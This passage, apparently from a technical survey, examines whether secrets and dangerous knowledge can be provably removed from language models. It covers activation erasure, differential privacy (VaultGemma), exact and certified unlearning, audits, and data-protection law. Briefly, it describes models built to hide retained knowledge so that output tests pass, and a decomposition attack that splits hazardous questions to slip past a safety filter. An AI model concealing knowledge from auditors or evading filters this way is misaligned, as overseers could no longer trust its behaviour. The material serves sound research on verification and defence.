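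Researchers do not yet know whether a secret can be fully erased from real activations. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method can do this without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arise. In the worst case, an activation could hold the secret in encrypted form, where no feasible test would find it. The near-chance scores of 2026 are progress, but they apply only to the classifiers that researchers tried.

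### From one activation to the whole model

Perfectly erasing a secret from the activation at one layer and one token guarantees only that the model can't recover the secret from that activation alone. Suppose the model stores the sign X₁ at one token and the sign X₂ at another. Each activation is independent of the secret, so a perfect eraser that treats the tokens separately removes nothing. But attention can bring both signs together at a later token, where an MLP can compare them and recover the secret. A proof would have to cover the activations at all tokens jointly, but most of the experiments described here used one vector for each text.

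Later layers cause a similar problem. Belrose and colleagues point out that an edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model may fail when applied together. They therefore fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit another eraser there, and continue through the last layer. Removing part of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. Each eraser still removes only linear traces of the secret, so the layers in between can use nonlinear ones.

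The theorems also don't cover secrets stored in the weights, because they apply to information that varies from one input to the next, and one person's diagnosis is the same in every prompt. If an MLP after the point of erasure stores the diagnosis, erasure can hide it only by removing the person's identity from the activations at every token.

### Two bounds on hidden-state leakage

Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose trained decoders recovered forgotten answers from the activations of unlearned models, also give a theorem that explains why tests of the output miss this information. A model multiplies its last activation, R, by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. So if moving R one unit along some direction v changes every score by the same amount, to within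 a small ε, the output barely reflects whatever the activation stores along v.

Let m be the average position of R along v for a given value of the secret Z. The theorem gives one bound for the activation and one for the next token, T, given the preceding text, C:

I(Z; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(m) / τ²)

I(Z; T | C) ≤ ε² Var(m)

The entropy power N(m) measures how widely m is spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. The first bound depends on the layers that produce R, and the second becomes zero if the output matrix maps v to zero. A model could therefore reveal nothing in its next token while its activation still contains a lot of information.

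The theorem assumes that the noise along v follows a normal distribution. It also assumes that this noise and the rest of the activation's variation are independent of both the secret and the preceding text. But the preceding text completely determines a transformer's activation, so real models cannot meet the independence assumption.

The first bound is also uninformative for any secret with a finite number of possible values, because N(m) is then zero. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it guarantees only that the activation holds at least zero information, though the true amount can be large. If the two averages are four standard deviations of noise apart, a threshold halfway between them gives the right diagnosis about 98% of the time.

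The main conclusion holds without these assumptions. If the output matrix maps v to zero, a network can store a secret along v without changing any output probability. This proves that a model can contain information that no test of its output can detect. It does not prove that unlearned models do so, and the evidence for that comes from the decoders.

The researchers' proposed fix, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), trains decoders at several layers to extract the forgotten text and trains the model to defeat them:

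loss = forget loss + α · retain loss − β · average decoder loss

On TOFU, PARS reduced the score for correct answers about the forgotten authors from 26.7 to 13.0, while the next best method reached 15.6. But when an attacker sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage score was still 73.7, down from 84.3 before unlearning. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "perfect" forgetting on this benchmark.

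PARS limited relearning more clearly on MUSE's news articles than on TOFU, where it did no better than NPO. On the news articles, after 75 steps of further training, its score for reproducing the text word for word was 26.8, against 39.5 for the best alternative. As with any model trained to pass an audit, decoders not used in the audit may still be able to recover the information.

### Which conditions feature ablation meets

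Setting a feature to zero on every input makes its contribution to the activation constant, so that contribution can no longer carry the secret. The whole activation is then independent of the secret if and only if the sum of the remaining features' contributions and the reconstruction error is independent of it. Ablation does not ensure that independence. Reisizadeh and colleagues note that feature-based methods typically assume that the sensitive information lies in a few identifiable directions.

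Clamping a feature to a negative value only when it is active does not even make the feature's own contribution constant. Suppose a feature responds to patients with diabetes, and the developer clamps it to −20 whenever it is active. Its contribution is −20 for those patients and 0 for everyone else, so the clamp itself reveals which patients have diabetes.

Zeroing the feature does not guarantee the weaker, linear kind of protection either. Let Δzⱼ be the difference between the average strength of feature j in patients with diabetes and in patients without it, and let Δe be the same difference for the reconstruction error. After ablation, the LEACE condition becomes

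Σ Δzⱼdⱼ + Δe = 0, with the sum running over the features that the developer did not ablate.

The earlier health example fails this test, because its reconstruction error was 1 in the third coordinate for patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else.

Developers can estimate the left-hand side from labelled examples. If it isn't zero, they can apply LEACE to the ablated activations. This would protect the secret against linear predictors at that layer, for the population the examples represent. The independence required for non-linear protection is much harder to check, and the usual search for features that are more active on protected text may not help. If the secret depends on whether two signs agree, each sign is equally common for either value of the secret, so the search would miss both features that reveal it.

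## Guarantees about training data: differential privacy, exact retraining and certified unlearning

Guarantees about training data cover secrets stored in a model's weights, which the theorems on erasing activations do not. These guarantees limit how much one person's data can have affected the model, or how far an edited model can differ from one trained without that data. The limits hold even if an attacker has the weights and can retrain the model.

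### Dalenius's goal and why it fails

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet this goal if attackers may have arbitrary auxiliary information.

Her example treats exact height as sensitive. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about Gross's height, but the attacker can use the database's average to calculate it exactly. This works even if Gross's data was never in the database.

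The general proof uses the same idea. A useful database must answer some question that the attacker could not answer before. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and someone who knows this answer and a patient's diagnosis tells the attacker only whether the two match. The hint reveals nothing about the diagnosis by itself, but the attacker can work out the diagnosis after getting the database's answer. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent this if they remain accurate enough to be useful.

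Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, admit that this attacker is "arguably contrived". But they conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", and real attackers have found plenty of useful outside information, such as voter lists. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A key can't protect a database in this way, because any of its users may be the attacker.

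The same applies to a language model with some features ablated, if it still tells users things they did not know. A promise that no attacker will do better with the model than without it is the same as Dalenius's goal, and a developer can keep it only against attackers whose prior knowledge is limited in some stated way.

### A promise about one person's data

Dwork's alternative compares two versions of the database, one with a person's record and one without. The average height of Lithuanian women would reveal Gross's height whether or not her record was included, so she loses nothing by taking part.

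In the version now common in machine learning, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If A is a training procedure, a result is a complete set of weights. The number ε limits how much more likely one record can make any result. Since D and D′ can swap places, ε also limits how much less likely a record can make it. The number δ allows a small probability that these limits fail. Dwork's original definition had no δ.

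The simplest way to achieve this is to add noise. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital adds random noise whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. The probability of publishing any given number then differs by at most that factor between a true count of 120 and a true count of 121.

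The definition limits what an attacker can conclude. If an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a record was used, a result with ε = 2 can raise the odds to at most e² : 1, or about 7.4:1, ignoring δ. That is a probability of 88%, so ε = 2 limits the attacker only loosely.

Differential privacy's guarantee also holds no matter what is later done to the trained model, a property that Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) call immunity to post-processing in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*. An attacker can probe the activations of a privately trained model, round its weights or fine-tune it on other text, and the bound for each training record still holds, whereas run-time ablation offers no comparable guarantee.

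The protection weakens when developers use the same data repeatedly. Under the basic composition rule, ε values add up, so two models trained on the same records, each with ε = 2, have a combined ε of 4, which allows a factor of about 55.

It weakens just as quickly when several records concern the same secret. For a group of k records, the factor is

e^(kε)

Dwork expected the bounds to "disintegrate with increasing group size", because the purpose of such a database is to reveal facts about large groups.

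### A language model trained this way

*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model that was, at its release, the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy would have protected only the fine-tuning data, since the model might already have memorised some of its pretraining data.

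Google used a method called DP-SGD. At each step, the program computes a gradient gᵢ for every training sequence in a batch, which is the change in the weights that this sequence calls for. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds them up, adds noise and divides by the batch size B:

update direction = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The limit C keeps each sequence's effect small, and the noise hides that effect. Large batches help because the signal grows with the number of sequences while the noise stays the same. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps.

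The resulting guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents, and a long document may span many sequences. Google's data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

The table shows what the group rule allows at ε = 2. The last column leaves out δ and assumes an attacker who initially puts the probability that the sequences were in the training data at 1 in 10,000.

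| Sequences that contain the fact | Largest factor on the odds | Suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 3.9% |
| 5 | about 22,000 | 69% |
| 7 | about 1.2 million | 99% |

These are upper limits, and the true leakage may be far smaller. But a limit of 22,000 gives a person almost no assurance, and someone with a public profile, or a document that other websites have copied, could easily appear five times. The allowance for failure also grows, from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ for five, but remains tiny.

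The limits in the table concern whether the sequences were used at all. Suppose the attacker already knows that one sequence about a patient was used and wants to know which of two diagnoses it contained. Replacing one version with the other means removing one sequence and adding another, so the largest factor is e⁴, or about 55, even for a single mention.

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the guarantee means the model "essentially does not know that fact" if a fact occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide it if many sequences contain it. They add that protecting each user would be better than protecting each sequence when developers know which user each piece of data came from. Web text rarely comes with that information.

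Tests are consistent with this description. Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi objected that most of these samples probably occurred only once. They instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of about the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

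Some of these completions may reflect predictable text, but in one case VaultGemma completed a long random-looking code from its first half, which nobody could do by guessing. The guarantee is weak for repeated text, so this does not contradict it. Diwan and colleagues counted repetitions in the Pile and had no access to Google's own data, so their counts do not show how many repetitions make VaultGemma memorise a passage.

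Private training also makes a model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the non-private Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma's average factual accuracy score was 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for the older GPT-2. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

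### Retraining without the data

Differential privacy has to be in place before training. A developer who receives a deletion request for a model trained without it can still achieve exact unlearning, which means producing a model from a training process that never used the deleted data. The obvious way is to retrain from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large language model.

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which takes less computation than full retraining. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each in isolation, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Within each shard, the developer trains on one slice of the data first and adds the others one at a time, saving a copy of the weights before each addition.

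Suppose there are 20 shards of ten slices each, and someone asks for the deletion of a record in the seventh slice of shard 3. The developer retrains shard 3's model without the record, starting from the copy saved before that slice was added. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so they can stay as they are.

SISA saves less retraining when the information is spread across shards. If five documents mention a person and the developer assigned documents to the 20 shards at random, those five will fall in about 4.5 different shards on average, and the model trained on each of those shards will need retraining. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues add that SISA requires a lot of storage and that each model may perform worse because it learns from only part of the data. With language models, the developer also has to run all 20 models to produce every answer.

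*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on the models the developer has released. This assumption is questionable for personal data, since people may well ask for deletion because of something a model revealed about them. Their requests can then depend on how the developer split the data, and retraining from scratch with a new split would not reproduce that dependence.

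### Certified removal from simple models

Certified unlearning tries to avoid retraining by editing the weights and proving that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define this for a training procedure A, a removal procedure M, a dataset D and a record x. M is ε-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

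e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

A second version allows a small failure probability δ, as in differential privacy. Retraining meets the definition with ε = 0. A differentially private model meets it without a removal step, because no single record had much influence on the model. Certified removal can also be easy for models that are not differentially private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels each case by looking up the most similar stored example, so deleting a stored record removes its influence completely.

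Edited weights can be numerically close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each record has its own coordinate. When the model is trained with a record, that record's coordinate has a non-zero weight. When it is retrained without the record, the weight is exactly zero. An edit that shrinks the weight to almost zero therefore still reveals the record's presence, because any non-zero value differs from what retraining would produce.

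Their own removal method works for linear models such as logistic regression. It moves the weights w in a single step to roughly where retraining would have put them:

w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the removed record's contribution to the gradient, and H describes how the loss on the remaining data curves around w. For logistic regression on suitably scaled data, the gradient that remains after the step has size at most

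1 / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With a million records and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01. The remaining gradient could still point to the removed record, so Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. Each further removal can add as much error as the first. After 100 removals, the bound in this example reaches 1, and the original noise may no longer be enough.

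Sekhari and colleagues extended this approach in 2021 by asking how well the edited model performs on new data. They defined deletion capacity as the largest number of records a developer can remove while keeping the expected loss on new data within a set amount of the best possible value. According to *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023), they showed that differentially private training provides some of this capacity automatically. Other methods can provide more by storing extra information about the training data, but that information can leak too.

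### Assumptions that language models break

These proofs depend on a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss. Guo and colleagues add a penalty that gives the bowl a single lowest point, and the theorems of Sekhari and colleagues, as restated in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022), rely on a similar assumption. Retraining then always ends at the lowest point, so a developer can estimate where that point would be without a given record.

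A large language model's loss has no such shape. Retraining on the same data in a different order can produce quite different weights, so there is no single set of weights that an edit should reach. The calculation would also be impractically large. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, and inverting it in the usual way takes on the order of 10²⁷ operations.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues review several newer methods that assume smoothness instead of convexity, meaning that the gradient cannot change too abruptly. One recent method needs neither assumption. It limits the size of the updates and fine-tunes the model on the retained data with added noise. But the more weights a model has, the more this noise can hurt its performance, which is a serious obstacle for language models.

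Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose protecting the data rather than the weights. The developer first trains a model on a version of the data protected by differential privacy or a probabilistic form of k-anonymity, then fine-tunes it on the original data to produce the model that people use. When someone requests deletion, the developer returns to the first model and fine-tunes it on the original data without that person's records.

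The proof works for any kind of model, because the deleted records can affect the new model only through the protected version of the data. The tests used tables and images. For a language model, the developer would need a protected version of a huge text collection, and making text private while keeping it useful is still very hard. The method also doesn't remove copies of the model that was in use before the deletion request, or answers saved from it.

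### Bounds on recovery after a change in the weights

Closeness to a retrained model does not tell us how easily an attacker could change the weights to bring the information back. In May 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, gave a bound for this. Take an unlearned model and add random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, many times over. Record how well each noisy copy performs on the forgotten material. If an attacker shifts the original weights by a total distance of at most η and the same kind of noise is then added, the score stays below a certain level with probability q. That level is the score that a share

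Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

of the noisy copies do not exceed, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, if q is 90% and η equals σ, the share is 98.9%. The developer finds the score that 98.9% of the noisy copies stay below, and that score is the limit for the attacker. If η is instead three times σ, only about one noisy copy in 100,000 may exceed the limit, so estimating the limit takes an enormous number of copies.

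This makes the bound much weaker than it sounds. In a model with a billion weights, the noise moves the weights a distance of about 32,000σ, while the bound allows the attacker to shift them by only a few times σ. The bound also assumes noise on top of the attacker's changes, and an attacker trying to recover the information has no reason to add any.

A second theorem extends the bound to models produced by certified unlearning, so developers need not repeat the test for each one. The guaranteed probability that the bound carries over is at most e^(−ε), which is about 90% for ε = 0.1 but only 14% for ε = 2, though the true probability may be higher. The proof also uses the whole distance η to cover the gap between the two models, so the bound does not cover a further shift of that size by an attacker, although the theorem is worded as if it did.

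Their experiments are more informative about current methods. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on several text-classification tasks, using data altered to make it hard to learn from. They then tried to unlearn three of the tasks using three methods, none of which was certified. On one task, accuracy rose from 76.1% to about 80% after each method, whereas a retrained model scored 66.1%. On another, unlearning seemed to have worked, but modest changes to the weights restored the ability.

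### Leftover knowledge near the forgotten examples

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, looked for traces of forgotten data that certification may miss. Without changing the model's weights, they altered forgotten images too slightly to notice and checked whether the unlearned model still recognised them when a retrained model did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found such traces for more than 7% of the forgotten images.

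They also prove that some disagreement between a certified model and a retrained one is inevitable, but this theorem has little force at strict settings. Its lower bound on the probability of disagreement is at most

2δ / (1 − e^(−ε))

For VaultGemma's ε and δ, this is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is hard to reconcile with the models being nearly the same.

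Two models retrained separately would also disagree on some inputs, so disagreement is not necessarily leakage. The one-sided result on the photographs is better evidence, because the unlearned models recognised altered images that the retrained ones missed. But it comes from image classifiers and mostly from methods without certification. The formal guarantee covers any test an attacker runs on the model, including a search for revealing inputs. If ε and δ are small, such a search cannot reliably tell the certified model from a retrained one.

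### Certifying without a retrained model

Developers usually use unlearning because retraining is impractical, so they have no retrained model to use as a reference. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested whether developers could do without one. They taught invented facts to nine small language models, tried to remove some of them, and also retrained each model without the facts targeted for removal. Different random seeds gave 45 cases.

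The test initially used fixed limits on how much damage a model could show and still pass. The retrained reference models, which should have been perfect examples of forgetting, passed the full test in only one of the 45 cases. Most failed because the limits were stricter than any model could meet on that task.

A more modest test worked better. It compares how well the model remembers the facts it was meant to forget with how well it handles similar facts it was never taught. This test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44. However, it needs enough untaught facts. With four forgotten and four untaught facts, every forgotten fact would rank above every untaught one by chance once in 70 tries, which is too often to reject any model when a developer is checking 20 candidates. With 16 untaught facts, the chance falls to one in 4,845.

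Passing this test shows only that nobody found evidence of remaining knowledge. Yang and Yeung also built models that kept the knowledge but hid it by lowering the scores of the supposedly forgotten answers just before the output. In 12 of the 45 cases, such a model passed every test that looked only at outputs. They argue that no finite set of questions can rule this out, because a model could keep the secret on all of those questions and reveal it on another. A clamp that suppresses an answer could pass in much the same way.

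Even comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can mislead if the test questions reuse the wording from training. Unlearned models that matched the retrained model on that wording still gave the facts they were meant to forget, when rephrased, about 17 times the probability that a model without those facts would have given.

### Why the final weights cannot prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even an auditor with full access to a model's weights cannot verify unlearning by inspecting them, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

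Training updates the weights using the average gradient of a small batch of records. Suppose a model has one weight and a batch contains two records with gradients of 2 and 4, which average 3. Two other records with gradients of 1 and 5 give the same average and therefore the same update. A developer who used the first pair could claim to have used the second, and nobody could disprove the claim from the resulting weight alone.

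Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that suitable replacements exist under realistic assumptions about how the data was collected, and find them for standard image models. A training log does not rule out forging, because the developer can replace the batches in the log while leaving every saved set of weights unchanged. An auditor who repeats the logged steps will get the same weights, up to the small numerical errors that different hardware produces anyway.

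They conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure that produced a model, and that an auditor must verify that the developer ran it. This fits the formal definitions well. Differential privacy and certified removal both compare the probabilities of results under two procedures, so a single set of weights has no ε.

The argument does less damage to other kinds of evidence. If a model recites a patient's random identity number, an auditor can reasonably conclude that the number was in its training data. Forging such a case would require other records that push the model towards exactly the same number, and a small mismatch in the gradients might be what causes the model to memorise it. Weights can therefore be good evidence that a developer failed to delete something, but they cannot prove that the developer deleted it.

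### Influence and what a model can say

These guarantees all limit how much particular data can influence a model, but they don't limit what the model can output. A model retrained without a patient's records may still infer that patient's diagnosis from what it learned about other patients. Differential privacy permits this kind of inference, just as it permits publishing the average height of Lithuanian women.

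These guarantees work even less well for dangerous knowledge, because it is usually spread over many documents. To keep the factor for a fact in 1,000 sequences down to 7.4, a developer would need an ε of 0.002 for each sequence. That would require so much noise that the model could hardly learn anything else that appears in only 1,000 sequences. At ordinary settings, a privately trained model is supposed to learn whatever many documents have in common, including what a developer wants to keep from users.

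By contrast, feature ablation can change what a model says about a whole topic, however many documents contributed to it, but it doesn't limit the influence of any one document. A developer could ablate features in a model trained with differential privacy and keep the original guarantee, as long as the choice of features doesn't depend on the protected records. Running the model on a patient's file to choose features uses that file again, so the ablation settings may reveal something about the patient that the weights did not.

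## What a guarantee for dangerous or personal information would have to state

Limiting the influence of someone's records on a model does not determine what the model will reveal. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that developers should certify outputs, because even certified closeness to a model retrained without those records guarantees nothing about what a model will output. This is right when closeness means only a small distance between the weights, since a small change in weights can completely change an answer. The claim is too strong for certified unlearning, which keeps the probability of any output close to the retrained model's. But the retrained model may also give the dangerous answer, so people still need a guarantee about outputs.

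### Building the statement

The developer must first define what the model must not reveal and what counts as revealing it. Even if an attacker succeeds only by naming all nine digits of a random identity number, partial leaks matter because they make the rest easier to guess. An attacker who knows six digits has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the other three, compared with a one in a billion chance of guessing all nine without a leak.

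The statement must also describe the attackers: whether they can only ask questions or also have the model's weights, how many questions they can ask, how much computing power they have, and what they already know. In countries where identity numbers contain the birth date, anyone who knows a person's birthday has far fewer digits to guess. The developer cannot allow for every possible piece of outside knowledge, since Dwork proved that no useful database could meet such a guarantee. The statement must assume that attackers choose their methods without knowing the identity number. Otherwise, the permitted methods would include a program that prints the right digits without using the model.

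An attacker's chance of success means little without a baseline. A guarantee protects the fact itself if it compares the attacker with someone who has no model, but it protects only the person's data, not what a model can infer about them, if the comparison is with someone who has a model retrained without that data. Yoon and colleagues define unlearning by comparison with retraining and accept several ways to measure the distance between the unlearned and retrained models. For dangerous knowledge, the fairest comparison is probably with someone who has a search engine and the models already open to the public.

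The developer then has to set a numerical limit on the excess risk. Even a limit of one in a million would let the model reveal three of the nine digits, since an attacker would still have only a one in a million chance of guessing the other six. A limit of eight in a billion would stop the model from reliably revealing a single digit, because that would raise the attacker's chance of success by nine in a billion.

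Small risks add up over many people. If a developer protects 10 million people by limiting the chance of revealing each person's number to one in a million, an attacker who tries all of them could expect to get up to about ten numbers. Risks also add up over questions, including those from different accounts, and over versions of the model, because an attacker can compare answers from before and after a removal.

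Repeated removals also make a model less useful. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that each removal starts from a model that earlier removals have damaged. If each removal lowered a test score by 0.5% of its current value, 100 removals would lower it by about 39%. The guarantee therefore has to state a minimum level of usefulness. Developers should measure usefulness on topics close to the removed one, because general scores can hide the damage there.

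Put together, the guarantee is

P(s, a, M) ≤ P(s, a, B) + r, for every secret s and attacker a that it covers, with U(M) ≥ u

P(s, a, M) is the highest probability that an attacker with resources a can get the secret s from M. The resources include the total number of questions the attacker can ask and everything the attacker already knows. M is everything the developer has released, including earlier versions of the model and their answers. B is the baseline, r is the permitted excess risk, U measures usefulness, and u is the minimum usefulness required.

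*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses similar notation for test results. It assigns a residual score to each kind of access and each point in time after removal that the developer evaluated, and sets a maximum acceptable score. The inequality is stricter because it also covers attacks that nobody has evaluated.

Outsiders need a way to check the claim. An auditor could give the developer invented records before training, ask for their removal later and then try to recover them. The records would have to look like real ones, though, or the developer could treat them differently.

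Auditors who compare a model with a retrained one also need to allow for chance. Yang and Yeung repeated the same retraining and found that the probability of a given fact could easily differ by a factor of about 2.5 between runs. An auditor who demanded a closer match would reject even a retrained model. When Yang and Yeung set their limits by this noise, their procedure certified a model in 15 of 45 cases and returned "uncertified" in the rest. A certification procedure needs the "uncertified" option, because otherwise it would count inconclusive cases as successes.

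### What a set of answers lets someone infer

Attackers may never need to ask the forbidden question. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had one language model break hazardous questions into harmless-looking ones, put these to a larger model behind a safety filter, and combine the answers. They then measured how far this had moved the first model towards the correct option of a multiple-choice question:

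leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p is the probability the first model assigns to the correct option. Multiplying by p_after gives more weight to rises that end near certainty. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores a hundred times as much as one from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

With a small Llama model as the attacker, average leakage on biology questions was 0.59, compared with 0.28 for a standard jailbreak, which tries to trick the larger model into answering the forbidden question itself. The filter also flagged the harmless-looking questions less often. A developer who checks only whether each answer is acceptable would miss most of this leakage.

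Glukhov and colleagues propose a formal limit for such attacks. A safeguard meets it if the expected leakage stays within a budget for every set of k questions and for every attacker whose prior beliefs belong to a stated collection. This closely resembles the inequality above, but it limits information instead of the chance of success. If each answer on its own leaks at most c, they prove that

total leakage ≤ k × c + a term for dependence between the answers

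The extra term is zero if the answers are independent of each other once the secret is known. Otherwise, it can account for the entire leak, as in the earlier two-sign example, where c is zero but the two signs together reveal the secret completely.

The safeguard they analyse in most detail gives the model's real answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks one bit and the budget is 0.1 bits over 100 questions. Ignoring dependence between answers, each may leak 0.001 bits on average, so t is 0.001 and the model gives a real answer to only one question in 1,000. Honest users get equally few real answers wherever the safeguard applies. The budget limits only the average leakage, so an attacker who asks 100 questions still has about a 10% chance of getting at least one real answer.

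They also prove that every safeguard of this kind can leave a model very useful only to people whose questions have little in common with the dangerous ones, unless the model's answers happen to make attackers more confident in harmless conclusions. Nobody can yet compute the worst-case leakage of a real language model, so the theorems describe how much usefulness developers would have to give up for such a guarantee but do not provide one.

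### One number and a body of knowledge

The table fills in the statement for two cases. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | One person's identity number | Dangerous biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Protected information | all nine random digits | the ability to complete any of a list of dangerous tasks |
| Attacker's access and budget | holds the weights, with unlimited computing | uses the hosted model for up to a year, from any number of accounts |
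| Auxiliary information | everything about the person except the number and documents that contain it | a biology degree, textbooks and the public web |
| Baseline | guessing | the same person with a search engine and public models |
| Permitted excess risk | eight in a billion | a political decision |
| Adding up | every person and every version of the model | all answers combined, including those of other models |
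| Usefulness to keep | almost everything | medicine, vaccine research and the teaching of biology |
| Verification | a proof, plus an audit of how the developer trained the model | trials with a harmless stand-in task |

A random identity number is the easier case. If nothing in the training data depends on the number, the model contains no information about it, and the excess risk is exactly zero even for someone who has the weights. The hard part is finding every copy, because a filter that looks for nine digits in the usual format may miss a number spelled out in words.

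Differentially private training can keep the promise even if the filter misses one copy. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, one training sequence can multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most about 7.4, plus a tiny allowance for failure. For the identity number, the chance could rise from one in a billion to at most 7.5 in a billion, which is within the permitted excess. If two sequences contain the number, the limit rises to about 56 in a billion, and the developer can no longer make the promise.

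Tests could hardly establish this, because auditors would have to plant more than 300 million invented numbers and recover none of them to show that even one method of attack stays within the limit.

Biological knowledge has no fixed forget set. Barez and colleagues distinguish a piece of knowledge, such as a specific fact, from a capability, which emerges when a model combines many pieces that may each be harmless alone. They expect developers to keep revising the target as they discover new ways for the capability to appear, and each revision changes what the guarantee covers. Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because the developer can identify the data to remove.

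Removing dangerous knowledge also damages a model's knowledge of useful science. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "concept bleeding" and attributes it to the vocabulary and reasoning that harmful and harmless tasks share. Barez and colleagues warn that removal may also weaken a model's safeguards, because a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them.

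The harm an answer does depends on what the user can assemble from it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has instructions from another source and needs the model only to explain a difficult step or supply one innocuous detail. An answer that is useless to a beginner could be decisive for that user. A guarantee that holds for beginners may therefore fail for trained biologists, and extending it to them would require the model to withhold a great deal of ordinary science.

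Measuring the excess risk is also difficult. A developer could ask volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in task with or without the model. If none of 300 volunteers with the model succeeded, their true success rate could still be about 1%, which is far too high if thousands of people might attempt the real task. The baseline also changes as public models improve. Any one model then adds less to what attackers can already do, so a model that fails this year could pass next year without having become safer.

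### What data protection law requires

European data protection law requires low risk rather than proof. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024. Under this opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data is "insignificant", both by direct extraction from the model and through queries. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anybody else, which depend on cost, time, technology and the additional information available.

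This standard covers the attacker's access, budget and auxiliary information, and it protects each person individually. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and HIPAA's expert route gives none for "very small". The test also sets no minimum for usefulness.

In its opinion, the EDPB accepts that some measures make it harder to obtain personal data through queries but may do nothing to stop someone with access to the model from extracting the data directly. It also treats success against known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. A developer who relied on run-time ablation alone would therefore struggle to show that a published model is anonymous. This would be easier to show for an internal model that only employees can use, since regulators may accept a different level of testing there.

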